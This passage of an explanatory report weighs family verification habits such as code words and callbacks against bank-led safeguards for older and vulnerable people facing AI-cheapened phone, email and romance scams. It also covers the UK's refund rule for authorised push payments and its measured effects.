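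That protection has weakened. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a fraudulent email from someone's social media data at $0.002 to $0.004, or $2,000 to $4,000 for a million emails. This covers only the writing. The profiling program that Chen and colleagues described cost up to $3 a person, so researching a million people could cost as much as $3 million. Criminals still have some reason to choose targets carefully, but less than they did in 2011.

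Automated scam calls have also become cheap. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested a program that held entire scam conversations by phone at an average cost of $0.39 a call, most of it for speech. The program got sensitive information from 52% of 240 participants, but they were paid volunteers playing a role, so real victims would probably be harder to deceive. More than 80% of the participants recognised that they were talking to software, though synthetic voices have improved since then.

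*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) measured the cost of romance scams in a simulated online environment. Medium-sized open models could run a scam unaided and reduced the cost by more than 90% compared with human workers. Very small models could not run one unaided, and the safety features of the most advanced models worked.

#### How one family's check protects another

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* also explains why checks can help people who never make them. A criminal who attacks everybody has to make a profit on average. Suppose each call costs 39 cents and one in 10,000 brings in $5,000, an average of 50 cents a call. If enough families checked to stop a quarter of the payments, the average would fall to 37.5 cents, and the criminal would lose money even though most families had changed nothing.

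Cheaper calls undo much of this. If each call costs four cents, checks would have to stop 92% of the payments to make the same business unprofitable. Few families have a code word, so checks now stop far less than that. A campaign to persuade a few more families is unlikely to drive these criminals away, though it would still protect those who took the advice.

### Which requests merit a check?

Every check takes somebody's time, and most requests are genuine. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are often right to do so, because the advice burdens everyone to protect a few. In one of his examples, an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. That averages six minutes a year for each user, or about one second a day, so a precaution that takes longer than that wastes more time than the attack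 does.

Agreeing on a code word might use up two years of that allowance in one conversation, which seems fair, but asking for it on every call would not be. However, Herley was writing about frauds in which banks generally refunded the victim. A mother who sends money to someone impersonating her daughter has authorised the payment herself and may never get it back, so she has reason to make more effort.

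To find the break-even point, suppose a callback costs $3, counting both people's time and any irritation, and exposes 90% of impostors. The callback is worth making if 0.9 × the chance that the request is false × the sum at stake is more than $3. The chances in this table are invented.

| Request | Chance that it is false | Smallest sum worth checking |
|---|---|---|
| The daughter's usual rent, to her usual account | 1 in 100,000 | $333,333 |
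| Money to a new account, with an ordinary explanation | 1 in 1,000 | $3,333 |
| Money to a new account, requested from a new number | 1 in 50 | $167 |
| Urgent, secret money after an accident | 1 in 2 | $7 |

The mother doesn't need to do the arithmetic. She should check any request to send money or give access to a new person or account, and she can let ordinary requests through. If false requests became ten times as common, the threshold in the second row would drop to about $333, so she would have to check more often.

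These averages don't fit every case. Losing $3,000 can ruin a household that has $4,000 in savings, so a poorer family should check smaller sums than the table suggests. The loss of goodwill also varies, since a daughter who has agreed to the rule will hardly mind the call, but it may insult a new client.

### People whom these checks serve badly

Code words and callbacks work only if there is someone to call. Many of the older people LaRubbio and colleagues interviewed relied on younger relatives for advice as well as verification. A person with no close family could ask a friend or neighbour to do this, but they may feel less able to interfere and have no standing with the bank. There seems to be no study of how well this works.

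Someone with dementia may forget the code word, forget that one exists, or fail to recall last Sunday's visit, which makes questions about recent events useless. A callback is easier to remember if the phone has a large button with the daughter's photograph on it, but the person must still think to press it. Measures the person doesn't have to remember, such as a low limit on transfers, are safer. The family needs to arrange them while the person can still decide who should have a say.

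Blind people can easily use a spoken code word, but official identity checks often make them depend on others. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* draws on interviews and Reddit posts. Participants described kiosks without raised buttons or Braille at American Social Security offices. One participant had to bring a friend and say her Social Security number out loud in the waiting room. Another was locked out of his online account because the system kept rejecting his photos of his identity card without a usable explanation.

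These failures create openings for impostors. A helper who reads the screen learns the number, and strangers nearby may too. In early 2025 the Social Security Administration stopped accepting identity checks by phone for many services and sent people to its website or an office, then partly reversed the change after protests. Several participants relied most on the phone, though it is also vulnerable to cloned voices. According to figures cited in the study, more than a tenth of older people in 35 states would have to travel over 45 miles to the nearest office. An agency that closes a weak channel therefore needs to offer a stronger one that the same people can use.

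### When the relative is the thief

All the checks described so far test whether the caller is really the daughter. They give no protection if the real daughter is stealing from her mother, because the daughter knows the code word, answers her own phone and remembers the pepper mill lid.

Wang and colleagues found that outsiders seldom stop theft by relatives or carers in time. Among the Reddit posts they studied about such exploitation that recorded an outcome, only 3.8% described someone preventing the loss, far below the share for scams by people posing as relatives. Isolation appeared as a tactic in 21% of the posts about exploitation by relatives or carers, more than in any other large category. Some of the gap in prevention must come from how people discover the two crimes, since a family notices a strange phone call at once but may not notice a carer's withdrawals for months.

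Giving one trusted relative control over everything therefore replaces one danger with another. In a safer arrangement, one person helps with the banking, a second receives alerts about large payments, and neither can change the contact details alone. Blind people and people with dementia have the most to gain from this, because they often have to give a helper their passwords.

### When nobody heeds the warning

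A relative can also be honest and correct but fail to stop the scam. Wang and colleagues counted 3,979 Reddit posts that recorded how an older person reacted to a warning, and in 68.0% the person resisted it or stayed involved with the scammer. The share depended heavily on the type of scam.

| Type of scam | Posts in which the older person resisted or stayed involved |
|---|---|
| Romance | 90.7% |
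| Investment | 86.3% |
| Impersonation of an organisation or authority | 31.5% |
| Phishing or account takeover | 28.2% |

Families seem able to interrupt a sudden scam, but have much more trouble with one that has gone on for months. By then the victim may trust the scammer as much as they trust their own daughter. One woman told her child that even if the man was a fraud, he was someone who "talks kindly to her". In 41.9% of 1,057 posts about confronting an older relative on Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum, the relative continued to believe in the scam. The true share may be lower, because people probably post more often when an argument has gone badly.

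Personal ties can even help the scammer. In one of the Chinese posts, a family spent a whole day persuading a grandmother to return an oxygen machine, but then the great-aunt who had introduced the seller phoned and changed the grandmother's mind.

Relatives noticed the fraud in 74.4% of the Reddit posts, and banks or other institutions in 2.3%. The forums attract worried relatives, so this overstates how often families are the ones who notice, but it still suggests that noticing is not the main difficulty. Without the older person's consent, a relative often has no legal power to stop a payment. Families had locked accounts or changed passwords in 33.3% of the posts where the older person accepted the warning, but only 8.9% of those where the person resisted.

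### A stranger rings from the hospital

A nurse calling about a real accident has no earlier relationship with the mother, who may not answer. In AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud*, a survey of 1,696 American adults, only 21% said that at least half the time they answered calls from people they didn't know. Among those aged 50 and over, it was 16%. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, treats answering such calls as a risk and recommends letting them go to voicemail. The nurse can leave a message that names the hospital and ward and asks the mother to ring the switchboard.

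The mother then calls back on the hospital's publicly listed number, without a personal relationship to rely on, and the ward has to decide whether she is really the patient's mother. Knowing her daughter's date of birth proves little, since an impostor could look it up. It is safer for the ward to call the next-of-kin number in the patient's record, if the daughter supplied one before the accident.

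The mother can act on the news without proof, since a false report would only waste her afternoon and give her a bad fright. If she checks only requests for money or private information, she can deal with any number of strangers without arranging anything with them beforehand.

### Personal ties for setup, software for the routine

The number of pairs seems much less of a problem if people do only the work that software cannot. A mother meets her daughter once to confirm the daughter's key or number, and helps again when the daughter loses her phone. Software checks every call and message in between. The human effort then depends on how many people join and how often they change phones, rather than on the number of pairs or messages.

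If each employee at the firm of 1,000 replaces their phone every three years, the firm handles about 333 recoveries a year. At 15 minutes each, these take 83 hours of a manager's time. If each employee instead made one three-minute check by hand every working day, the checks would take 50 hours a day across the firm.

Several parts of this arrangement already exist, including Google's recovery contacts and its silent confirmation of calls between contacts. Repetition doesn't make software less reliable, so a rise in the number of attacks barely affects it. The human steps can be slow and careful because they are rare.

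But both people need compatible phones, and a faked recovery or a hijacked account still defeats the software. Even without these problems, the method would only establish who is asking. It would not protect someone who knows he met his investment adviser online last month, and investment scams cost far more than scams in which someone poses as a relative.

### Making banks carry the loss

A bank can see things that a family can't. It may know that the account about to receive the mother's money opened last week and has already taken payments from six strangers. It can also hold a payment for someone who has no relatives, forgets code words or refuses to listen to warnings. But it may lack a reason to spend money on doing so when the customer bears the loss.

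Britain changed that incentive in October 2024. Banks and other payment firms must now refund most customers whom scammers trick into sending money within the country, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), examined the first year. "APP" stands for authorised push payment, a transfer that the victim approves.

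| | Result |
|---|---|
| Money lost to these scams | About 21% lower than in 2023, or £73 million a year |
| Share of losses refunded | 65%, up from 54% |
| Extra yearly costs for payment firms, apart from refunds | £44–56 million |
| Claims refused because the customer took too little care | About 3% by value |

PSR (2026) reports a higher refund rate of 88% up to March 2026, apparently because it counts only claims that the rule covers.

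One objection to refunds is that customers will stop being careful. Frontier Economics found no evidence of this, but only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, and it couldn't have made the others careless. Carelessness could still grow as more people learn about the rule.

The fall in losses is harder to attribute to the rule. It applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier Economics points out that the five firms which had received the most fraud for their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while none of the five lowest cut theirs by more than 23%. This fits the idea that firms with more to lose tried harder, and firms said in interviews that the rule had driven their spending. But unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own, which weakens this evidence. On the other hand, fraud might have grown without the rule, in which case the benefit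 was larger than £73 million.

Some criminals may have switched to other kinds of payment. Losses to scams that sent money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, the net reduction in losses would be only £34 million, less than the firms' extra costs. That assumption is pessimistic, and the two sets of figures cover different periods, but whether the rule saved more than it cost depends heavily on how much fraud it displaced. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, although they had been rising before the rule.

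There is less evidence about delays. British firms strengthened payment holds among other controls, but Frontier Economics does not separate the effect of the holds from that of better monitoring and warnings. One Reddit post in Wang and colleagues' study described banks stopping a relative from wiring $40,000 to a scammer. Two of the banks said their policies were only a few months old. The PSR plans to consult on changes to the refund rule this month, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

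### Who should do what?

Americans see blocking online scams as a shared responsibility. In the AP-NORC poll, 65% said banks and card companies had a great deal or quite a lot of responsibility, 58% said the same of social media companies, and 57% said the same of individuals. Among people aged 60 or over, 77% said this of banks.

The British evidence is imperfect, but it favours giving banks the larger share of responsibility for bank transfers. Banks can protect customers who would fail every check their family uses, and a firm that has to pay for fraud can improve its controls for millions of people at once. No trial has shown a comparable effect from code words or callbacks. Banks can also refund victims after every other defence has failed.

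Banks still need information from relatives. A bank can see that a payment is unusual, but only someone who has spoken to the daughter knows that she is safe at work. Wang and colleagues suggest that a sudden large transfer to a new account could wait for approval from a family member whom the customer chose in advance. During the delay, the relative could check the story and, unlike most relatives now, refuse the payment. Since the chosen relative could be the thief, the customer should be able to name a second person. A bank employee could review the payment for a customer who has nobody to name.

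Refund rules for bank transfers don't help with payments that leave the banking system. In the Reddit posts that stated an outcome, victims recovered something in 3.5% of cases involving cash, 4.0% involving gift cards and 4.3% involving cryptocurrency. A mother about to read gift card numbers to a caller can't rely on a bank to cover the loss, so she still has to ring her daughter first.
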